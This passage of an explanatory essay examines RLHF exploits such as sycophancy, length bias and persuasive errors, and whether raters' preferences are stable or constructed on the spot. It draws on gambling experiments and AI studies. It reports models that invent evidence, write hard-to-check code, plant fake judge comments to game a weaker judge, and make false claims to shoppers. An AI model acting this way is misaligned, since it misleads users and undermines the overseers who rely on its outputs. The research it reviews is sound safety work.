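# Do length bias, sycophancy and persuasive errors betray a stable human preference or exploit one constructed on the spot?

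## How models learn from human approval, and two accounts of the preference behind it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, to produce answers that people score highly. It suits tasks where people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can define one. For example, a developer who cannot write a rule for a helpful reply can still show people two replies and ask which is better.

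Models trained on human approval have learned to win it by padding their answers, agreeing with users who need correcting (sycophancy), and making mistakes that look right. These behaviors are exploits, meaning that they raise approval scores without the improvement developers wanted the scores to track. The usual complaint that exploits fail to give people what they really prefer assumes that people held a preference before anyone asked. Half a century of experiments on judgment gives reasons to doubt that they always do. Sometimes people construct a preference while they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. If a chatbot's flattery influenced that process, it is less clear that the person had an earlier preference for the flattery to betray.

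### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual pipeline into three phases. First, developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. In the second phase, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, the rater, picks one. The developers use many such picks to train a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for each answer. In the last phase, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

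Getting numbers out of picks requires an assumption about how the one produces the other. The popular assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, a rater picks A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability of choosing A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A is chosen 50% of the time when the gap is 0 and about 73% of the time when it is 1. Conversely, if A is chosen at a rate of $p$, the gap is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable, so the rewards express choice frequencies on a log-odds scale.

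Much of the research on exploits draws on two public collections of such choices. One is HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The two exercises produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness, and roughly twenty workers supplied some 80% of the data.

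The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. When the researchers judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The other collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before the site reveals the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fit the Bradley-Terry model to these votes to rank the models. They counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at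 over 3 million. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Its votes are used to produce a leaderboard, and researchers also train reward models on them.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

A language model trained only to maximize reward would start producing text unlike anything the raters had judged, where the reward model's scores mean little. So developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that a large β keeps the model close to its start, while a small one allows more aggressive optimization for reward.

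The best possible result under this penalty has an exact form. Writing $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ for the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the optimum is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal model $\pi^{*}$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to 1. $\pi^{*}$ is optimal because average reward minus the penalty equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained model and $\pi^{*}$, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same.

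To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in a cue, such as a compliment to the user, and pick the answer with the cue 60% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the cue by exp(ln(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 57.7. If the starting model put the cue in 20% of its answers, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 14.4, and the cue appears in just over 93% of answers after training.

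The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Factor by which the odds of the cue rise | Share of answers with the cue (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65.5% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 93.5% |

At β = 0.1, increasing the share of responses with the cue from 20% to 93.5% raises the average reward by about 0.30, while the drift penalty offsets only about 0.13 of that gain. Although four in ten of the raters' choices went against the cue, the trained model's behavior barely reflects them.

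The illustration assumes that the reward model learned the gap exactly and that training reached the optimum. Real training uses algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which only approximate the optimum, so actual shifts may be smaller. Leaving out the reward model does not prevent these shifts. Rafailov and colleagues propose a method that trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, but it has the same optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this kind of amplification for agreement with the user.

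Amplification is part of what training is meant to do, though. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half its answers. Good code may likewise be rare in the text a model learned from, and training should make it common in the model's output. If raters prefer correct answers 60 percent of the time, the same arithmetic makes the model's answers almost always correct. Amplification helps only if what raters prefer is worth having, which can't be determined from how often they choose it.

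### Three scores, and two places for a gap

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are often all called "reward": what people want from the model, such as a program that works; what raters approve, usually after looking for a few minutes; and what the reward model predicts they would approve. Training directly raises only the predicted approval.

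An exploit can make predicted approval diverge from actual approval. Wen and colleagues cite an older system that learned to write summaries that scored highly on an automatic measure of word overlap, but readers could barely read them and were not fooled. To look for this kind of gap, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two reward models agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was now exploiting quirks of that reward model.

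The other gap lies between what raters approve and what they want. Here the language model exploits the raters' own mistakes. Wen and colleagues consider this more harmful than exploiting the reward model, because people can reject a bad answer only if they can tell it is bad. It should also be harder for a language model to learn, since training gives it the reward model's scores and no direct access to human ratings. But the reward model learned from those ratings, so if raters overrate confident prose, the reward model is likely to overrate it too, and a language model that exploits this bias in the reward model will often exploit it in the raters as well.

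It is sometimes hard to tell whether a reward model has mispredicted raters' preferences or correctly predicted that they would prefer a wrong answer. In one test by Bai and colleagues, the reward model compared a frank admission of ignorance about how American presidential elections work with a fluent explanation that got the number of electors wrong. It strongly favored the explanation. The researchers had written both answers, and they suggest that the reward model failed because it had been trained only on text written by models. If so, it mispredicted what raters would prefer. But raters who let dead links pass might well have picked the fluent answer too.

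It is reasonably clear what people want from a program that either works or doesn't, but much less clear how long they want an answer to be or how much sympathy they want. The Bradley-Terry model does not help here, because it assumes that some hidden reward generated the choices. If people choose the answer with a compliment 60% of the time, it could be because six in ten always like compliments and four never do. It could also be because each person wavers, or because people have no view on compliments and chose whatever caught their attention. The model gives the same reward gap, 0.405, in all of these cases.

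### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The classic evidence that preferences can depend on how people are asked comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The big-prize bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

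In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet of each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. If choices and prices both express how much a person values a bet, the chosen bet should get the higher price. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the big-prize bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Carelessness would have produced errors in both directions. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since they felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about those they did not.

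In a third experiment, fourteen students made each choice three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. Six of them always put a higher price on the riskier bet after choosing the safer one, and five more sometimes did. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points all three times and priced it at 400 each time. He priced the bet he kept rejecting, an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points, at 500, then 650, then 550.

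Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to how people work out each answer. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the chance of winning. One student said his view of the big-prize bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something."

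The researchers then tried to talk eleven of the students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the interviewer showed how to take their points repeatedly by selling them the big-prize bet at their own high price, swapping it for the safer bet they preferred, buying that back at their own low price, and starting again. Two refused to change their answers and insisted that these reflected how they felt.

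Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, whereas economists had assumed that answers reveal preferences people already have. The article opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire's view fits preferences best, at least when the options are complex or unfamiliar.

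The finding has held up well, but it has important limits. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, and 87% of the players who chose the safer bet in one typical pair priced the other higher. Economists who ran their own version to discredit the result found the reversals again. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who rate chatbot answers seldom face similar pressure. Slovic also reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like dinners and cinema passes, which are harder to match to a price in dollars.

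A later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to overpricing of the big-prize bet. People named a price for the bet but preferred the cash when offered either the bet or that amount. Slovic warns against concluding that the choices showed people's true preferences and the prices were wrong, because "overpricing" means only that the price was high compared with the choice.

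RLHF mostly collects choices, so a clash between choices and prices does not show that the choices people make when rating chatbots are unsteady. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) offers some evidence that these choices are steady, based on 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on models that never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, among returning voters as well as newcomers. Yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, which suggests that voters' standards for an acceptable answer rose without changing how they ranked the models. These results are aggregates, so they do not show whether any one voter would repeat a vote.

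The wording of a question affects choices too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short stretches of driving in a simple game with fixed rules for scoring points. Some of the experiments changed only the question raters were asked, and in some settings this changed which stretch they preferred. The researchers conclude that RLHF ratings are better understood as survey answers than as readings of a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same criticism of RLHF in general, though they grant that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. They worry about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They also present direct evidence of raters answering inconsistently.

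### Three readings of an exploit, and what each predicts

When raters approve an answer because of some cue and the approval looks like a mistake, they may have made a factual mistake by not noticing that the answer failed an external standard, meaning a test that does not depend on anyone's approval. This explanation assumes little about psychology, only that someone who asks for a working program wants one. If it is right, nearly all raters should stop approving the answer once they learn that it failed, under any fair wording of the question. If they see the failed test and still approve, they probably cared about something else.

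The exploit may instead have missed a stable preference. No test settles how long an answer should be, but a person may consistently prefer short answers and still pick a long one in a hurry because it looks thorough. In that case, better-placed judgments should converge against the exploit. The same person should keep choosing the short answer when asked with more time, in another format or a month later. Ghafouri and colleagues list similar signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does, and fits with the person's related attitudes. If the judgments converge on the long answer instead, it is hard to call the length an exploit at all.

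On the other account, the user had no settled preference beforehand. The cue helped create one, as the $16 prize helped create a price. Later verdicts should then depend on how someone asks for them. A user who looks back on a flattering reply may approve of it again if asked whether it felt supportive, but disapprove if asked whether it gave good advice. On this account, neither verdict is better evidence of what the user preferred all along.

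Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shift as they reach a decision, and that these shifts had receded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. This fits the idea that people build preferences for the decision at hand. But the preferences returned to a baseline, which a stable preference would provide.

A change of mind is therefore weak evidence for either account, because people would change their minds if their first judgment missed a stable preference, and could also do so if they constructed the preference on the spot. Researchers can distinguish the accounts by checking whether different kinds of later judgment agree with each other. Both accounts can also be true at once, since a user may misjudge whether some medical advice is accurate, hold a firm preference for plain language, and have no prior view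 on how warm the tone should be.

The documented cases rely on several kinds of judgment on reflection:

- More time: people without a deadline judge what raters had only minutes to look at.
- More information: the rater learns a fact that was missing, such as a test result or a correction.
- Sight of the outcome: the user rates the advice again after seeing what came of it.
- Longer experience: people judge a model after days or weeks of use, where the first rating followed a single exchange.
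- Awareness of conflict: the rater sees that two of their own verdicts do not fit together and decides which to keep, as the students did in the interviews about their bets.

These differ in how strongly they influence the answer. Extra time lets the rater think about the question without outside pressure. An interviewer who shows a student how he could be made to lose his points is arguing for consistency, and the student's final answer may come as much from that argument as from any preference he had before the interview.

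## Wrong answers that persuaded raters in reading and programming tasks

Wen and colleagues looked for persuasive errors in programming problems and questions about long texts, both of which had known answers. They wanted to know whether training a model on approval makes it right more often or only makes it look right more often.

### The models, the rewards and the raters

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a public set of questions about stories and magazine articles of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

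Both starting models were small, with about seven billion parameters: Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The researchers fine-tuned them on examples and then trained them with PPO against three different rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for reading, which had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. Those people had no time limit.
- A general reward model for reading, which had learned from about 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes.
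- A simple-test reward for programming, which a program earned by passing the two easiest tests for its problem.

The simple tests stood in for human ratings of programs because there were too few ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. Passing the two easiest tests predicted raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as one rater's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

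People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. The researchers hired 45 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork and kept the 35 who did well enough in a practice round. Some of the others had agreed with whatever the model said. The programmers were 10 students with Python experience, from a starting group of 20.

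Readers had three minutes to check the model's argument against the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run tests. For a verdict given with full confidence, they earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, yet approval rose in all of them and the raters' verdicts got worse:

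| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from the trained model failing on different questions.

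If correctness did not change, we can also work out which mistakes the raters added. Accepting another wrong answer raises both approval and the error rate, while rejecting another right answer raises the error rate but lowers approval. In programming, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so nearly all the new mistakes came from accepting faulty programs. With the task-specific reading reward, the error rate rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0. Raters therefore accepted 10.8 points more wrong answers and rejected 4.8 points more right ones, so the arguments had become a worse guide to both.

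Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible raters do not explain the results. Raters also put no less effort into checking those answers. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, while programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

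### How the wrong answers persuaded

The reasons raters gave for their verdicts show what training changed. The reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, its arguments defended one option throughout, and the invented evidence supported it. For a question about funding open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up figures for economic gains in Britain and Australia. The rater agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In other cases the model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so confirming that a quotation was real did not reveal the error.

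The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater typically tried. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. But the untrained model had divided its program into separate functions, and the rater could see where the mistake was. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions, more tangled branching, and fewer of the obvious errors that raters tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters who could not follow the code had to rely on their own simple tests, and the training had rewarded passing simple tests.

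After the model was trained, readers more often accepted a wrong answer with 100% confidence, whereas programmers were mostly 75% confident when they made mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### Whether ordinary training would do the same

In an appendix to the experiment, the researchers replaced the flawed reward and trained the models again, rewarding them only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Raters then judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters accepted wrong answers much less often than after the original training. On the reading task, the model had not been rewarded for explaining itself well, and many raters found its explanations unconvincing and chose "not sure." On the programming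 task, raters became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the answers were correct.

Reinforcement learning did much less harm when the reward distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the models learned to persuade because their rewards could not make that distinction. Those rewards may have inherited the raters' weaknesses, as Wen and colleagues suppose, or they may have been assigned without the facts needed to judge the answers.

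Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the models in the reading experiments usually lacked the facts needed to answer the questions. They noticed that the models they trained with the original code gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, without any of the story. (A table in the original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but the main text does not discuss the omission.) Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, training could improve little except how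 plausible the model sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text, but they did not establish which of the other changes removed it.

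Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. Many do, but with this reply they concede that the experiment tested training with a reward that could not check the answer. The critique repaired only one of the three settings and used no human raters, so it does not show that people would have judged the repaired model's answers more accurately. For programming, it reports that the code cut off about 35% of the prompts and capped programs at 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged dense code, but the critique did not retrain the model without them.

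This criticism weakens the finding about training more than the finding about people. Readers who had the whole passage accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with a reward model that didn't have the passage. It is much less certain how often ordinary RLHF would teach a model to persuade people of wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the original experiment greatly overstates its effect.

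### Persuasive errors in later experiments

Later experiments show models learning to persuade even when the judge can see the full question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker Gemini model, which could read the whole problem and the proposed solution, judged whether the final answer was correct, and its verdicts were the reward. Accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of about 73%. With further training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

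The trained model had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that posed as the judge's own. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained these fake comments. People would probably not fall for that trick, so the experiment is weaker evidence about human raters than about weak judges in general. It also suggests why Wen and colleagues and their critics could get such different results, since the same training first improved the model and later made it worse.

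Two remedies helped. Rewarding correct final answers directly raised accuracy to about 77%, in line with the appendix experiment on human raters. Adding a critic, a second role for the same model that argued against each solution, raised peak accuracy to about 75% and prevented most of the later decline. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer, because otherwise it won almost every time by writing at length. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better, the usual format in RLHF, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

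In the reading task, the model often could not know the answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had been given the relevant information. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The models, trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, played a shop assistant. A customer who could see only prices asked for a certain feature. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it did not, or left the question open.

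Before RLHF, one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the opposite. Afterwards, it did so in 67.9%. Where the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating also rose, to more than 80%.

The researchers then asked whether the training had confused the model about the products or changed only what it told customers. They took the probability $p$ that the model gave to a statement in a multiple-choice question as its belief, and compared it with its claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false." Their Bullshit Index is

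$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely (or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would). An index near 1 means that beliefs hardly affect claims. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers conclude that the model had mostly not lost track of the truth but had stopped reporting it.

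A model that calls almost every statement true will score as more indifferent to truth on this index partly because it gives that answer so often. For a given difference in average belief between the statements a model calls true and those it calls false, the correlation is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share it calls true. If $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this factor drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The false claims about products are stronger evidence than the index because they do not depend on any measure of belief.

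After training, the most harmful tactic was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The loss to the customer associated with paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale of how well the purchase served the customer. Checking each statement would not have protected the customer, just as checking quotations did not protect the readers.

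Models fabricate claims even faster when they are rewarded directly for persuasion, which RLHF does not do. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), two small Qwen3 models were rewarded only for how far they shifted a simulated listener's belief. With stubborn listeners, their fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps.

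### Whether the time limits created the effect

Wen's readers had three minutes for a text of 5,000 tokens, which is nearly 4,000 words and takes about a quarter of an hour to read at 250 words a minute. The questions came from *QuALITY*, and Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had designed them to be hard to answer by skimming. They gave some people 40 seconds with the text and 5 more to answer, and on half of the questions, most of these people chose wrongly. Wen's readers may have accepted wrong answers because they had no time to find the right ones.

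The time limit probably explains why the readers did so badly to begin with. Even before RLHF, more than 40% of their verdicts were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After training with the task-specific reward, 58.5% were wrong. The time limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the increase by itself. Readers who merely ran out of time would have moved toward 50%, so to do worse than that, they had to take something in the arguments as evidence for the wrong answer.

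A longer time limit might still have helped the raters resist the wrong answers. Nobody has shown the same arguments to readers with three minutes and to readers with an hour, so the size of the effect without time pressure is unknown. The limit was generous by RLHF standards, though. Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a comparison.

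People do not necessarily use all the time they are given. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions in science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Each conversation could last five minutes, but the average was 1.2 minutes. The last conversation of the first experiment was about a question the student felt unsure of. The chatbot always took the opposite side, and it won the student over 79% of the time. It succeeded 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be chance. Students were 51% accurate on these questions before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

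These students could not look anything up, so more time would only have let them think longer, whereas Wen's readers could have used it to reread the passage. The chatbot was also following instructions to persuade and had not learned to do so from people's approval. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that removing the time limits in the reading and programming tasks would be enough to stop wrong answers from persuading raters. The limits probably increased this effect rather than causing it.

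### A mistaken belief or a missed preference

Wen's raters were asked to judge whether an answer was correct, not whether they liked it, and they earned more when they were right. Their aim was therefore fixed before they saw any argument, and a rater who accepted a faulty program had a false belief about it. That belief explains the error without assuming that the rater had a hidden preference for working programs or that the model had created a new preference for faulty ones.

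If this is right, raters should withdraw their approval once they learn the facts. Wen and colleagues did not go back and tell them, but Jones and colleagues did something similar by showing students the correct answer after each conversation with a chatbot. Among students it disagreed with, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In a second experiment without this feedback, whether the chatbot had been right or wrong before made no reliable difference to how persuasive it was. So people adjusted when they could see the errors, but imperfectly. The always-wrong chatbot still persuaded 61% of the students in the fifth conversation, where they had been least sure of their answers.

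Wen's readers had no opinion about each story beforehand and constructed one on the spot, in three minutes, largely from the model's argument, much as the students in the gambling experiments based a price on the size of a prize. The readers' opinions could be checked against the story, but the price of a bet has no similar check because different people can reasonably value the same bet differently.

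Checking a program is almost mechanical. People wrote the 34 tests, and a buggy program might pass them all, but whether it passes does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. The reading task is less clear-cut because its "correct" answers are themselves human judgments. Pang and colleagues took a majority vote among the question's writer and three or five others who had read the whole text without a time limit. These readers spent 50 to 60 minutes on a text and its 20 questions, and earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority. So wrongly approving an answer in this task means disagreeing with the judgment the majority reached on reflection.

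That judgment is well supported. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to fresh readers, the majority answer matched the official one on 93.5% of them, and on 89.1% of those that skimmers had failed. Some of this agreement comes from selection, because the researchers had discarded the nearly 12% of questions that readers found ambiguous or could not agree on. Some of the remaining questions also call for interpretation, such as how a character feels about a car advertisement. But the readers were all interpreting the same text, which is the obvious reason they reached the same answers while working separately.

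Ordinary RLHF rarely gives raters such a definite aim. Someone voting on Chatbot Arena may prefer an answer because it seems true, because it is pleasant to read, or both. Learning that the answer is false removes the first reason but not the second. People can also agree much less about how an answer is written than about facts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Pang's readers typically reached 0.71 on the answers to questions about a text. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues asked people to label responses for faults such as empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers, and the labelers' agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18.

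## A shopping assistant whose users lowered their ratings once they saw the outcome

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people consulted a chatbot about a product, decided whether to buy it, and rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then learned whether it was what they needed, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, never told their raters which of the answers they had accepted were wrong. Liang and colleagues later tested the same shopping chatbots in *Machine Bullshit*.

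### Rating an expected result and rating an actual one

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy gets little out of the answer itself. The benefit comes later, from owning the television. A user who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation can only go by how they expect the purchase to turn out, which Liang and colleagues call foresight. A rating based on how it did turn out uses hindsight. Both estimate the value of the advice, and the two estimates have the same form:

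$$V = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is one way the facts might be (the television has 8K resolution, or it doesn't), $U(s)$ is how well the user fares in that case, and $P(s)$ is its probability. For the foresight value, $P(s)$ is the probability the user assigns to $s$ after talking to the chatbot. For the hindsight value, $P(s)$ comes from something the conversation can't influence, such as an inspection of the product or a simulation that doesn't use the conversation as input. The chatbot's words still affect the hindsight value, but only by changing what the user does next.

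In one example from the paper, a simulated customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest television that has it. The chatbot's private information lists television A at $1,860 with 8K, B at $1,010 with no resolution given, and C at $1,438 with 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. One trained on hindsight ratings recommended C, which the customer bought.

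Suppose an 8K television is worth $2,000 to the customer and any other television is worth nothing (these values are invented, but the prices are from the example). If the chatbot honestly recommends C, the customer expects to gain 2,000 − 1,438 = $562. If it says that B has 8K and the customer is 95% sure of it, the expected gain is 0.95 × 2,000 − 1,010 = $890. The customer is therefore happier with the unfounded claim when the conversation ends, and would be as long as they were more than about 79% sure of it. If B turns out not to have 8K, the customer is down $1,010 and will then give a higher rating to the chatbot that recommended C.

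A chatbot rewarded for the ratings users give before they see the outcome can increase its reward either by finding them a better product or by making them expect one. It can raise their expectations even when no better product is in stock.

### Training on simulated customers

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shop assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy in each, and said which store's service it preferred. Each assistant was trained on 10,000 of these comparisons. In the ordinary version, the simulated customer compared the stores without knowing how its purchases had turned out. In the second, called partial hindsight, it was first told whether each product it had bought met its requirement. In the third, it was given full information about the outcome.

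The researchers measured how customers fared by scoring each purchase from the product facts. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. If the product has the feature, its score is the lowest price of any product with that feature divided by the price the customer paid. In the television example, C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

For Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, satisfaction and this utility score (both on a scale from −1 to 1) came out as follows:

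| What the simulated customer knew when giving feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Whether the purchase met the requirement | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Full information about the outcome | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Satisfaction with the ordinarily trained chatbot was close to the maximum. But its average score was −0.71, and no purchase can score below −1, so at least 71% of its customers bought a product that lacked what they had asked for. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained without a reward model, and when they tested restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

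These results depend on simulated customers behaving like people. To check this, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. In every scenario, the majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer, and the simulated customer's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. That is encouraging, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

Training with hindsight didn't make the chatbot fully honest either. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot had information showing that a $950 model and a $770 model both had them. After training with partial hindsight, it told the customer that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it and overpaid by $180, but partial hindsight would reveal only that the racks adjust. A hindsight rating is still based on limited facts, so a model can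 exploit whatever the rater hasn't found out yet.

### What people did when they learned the result

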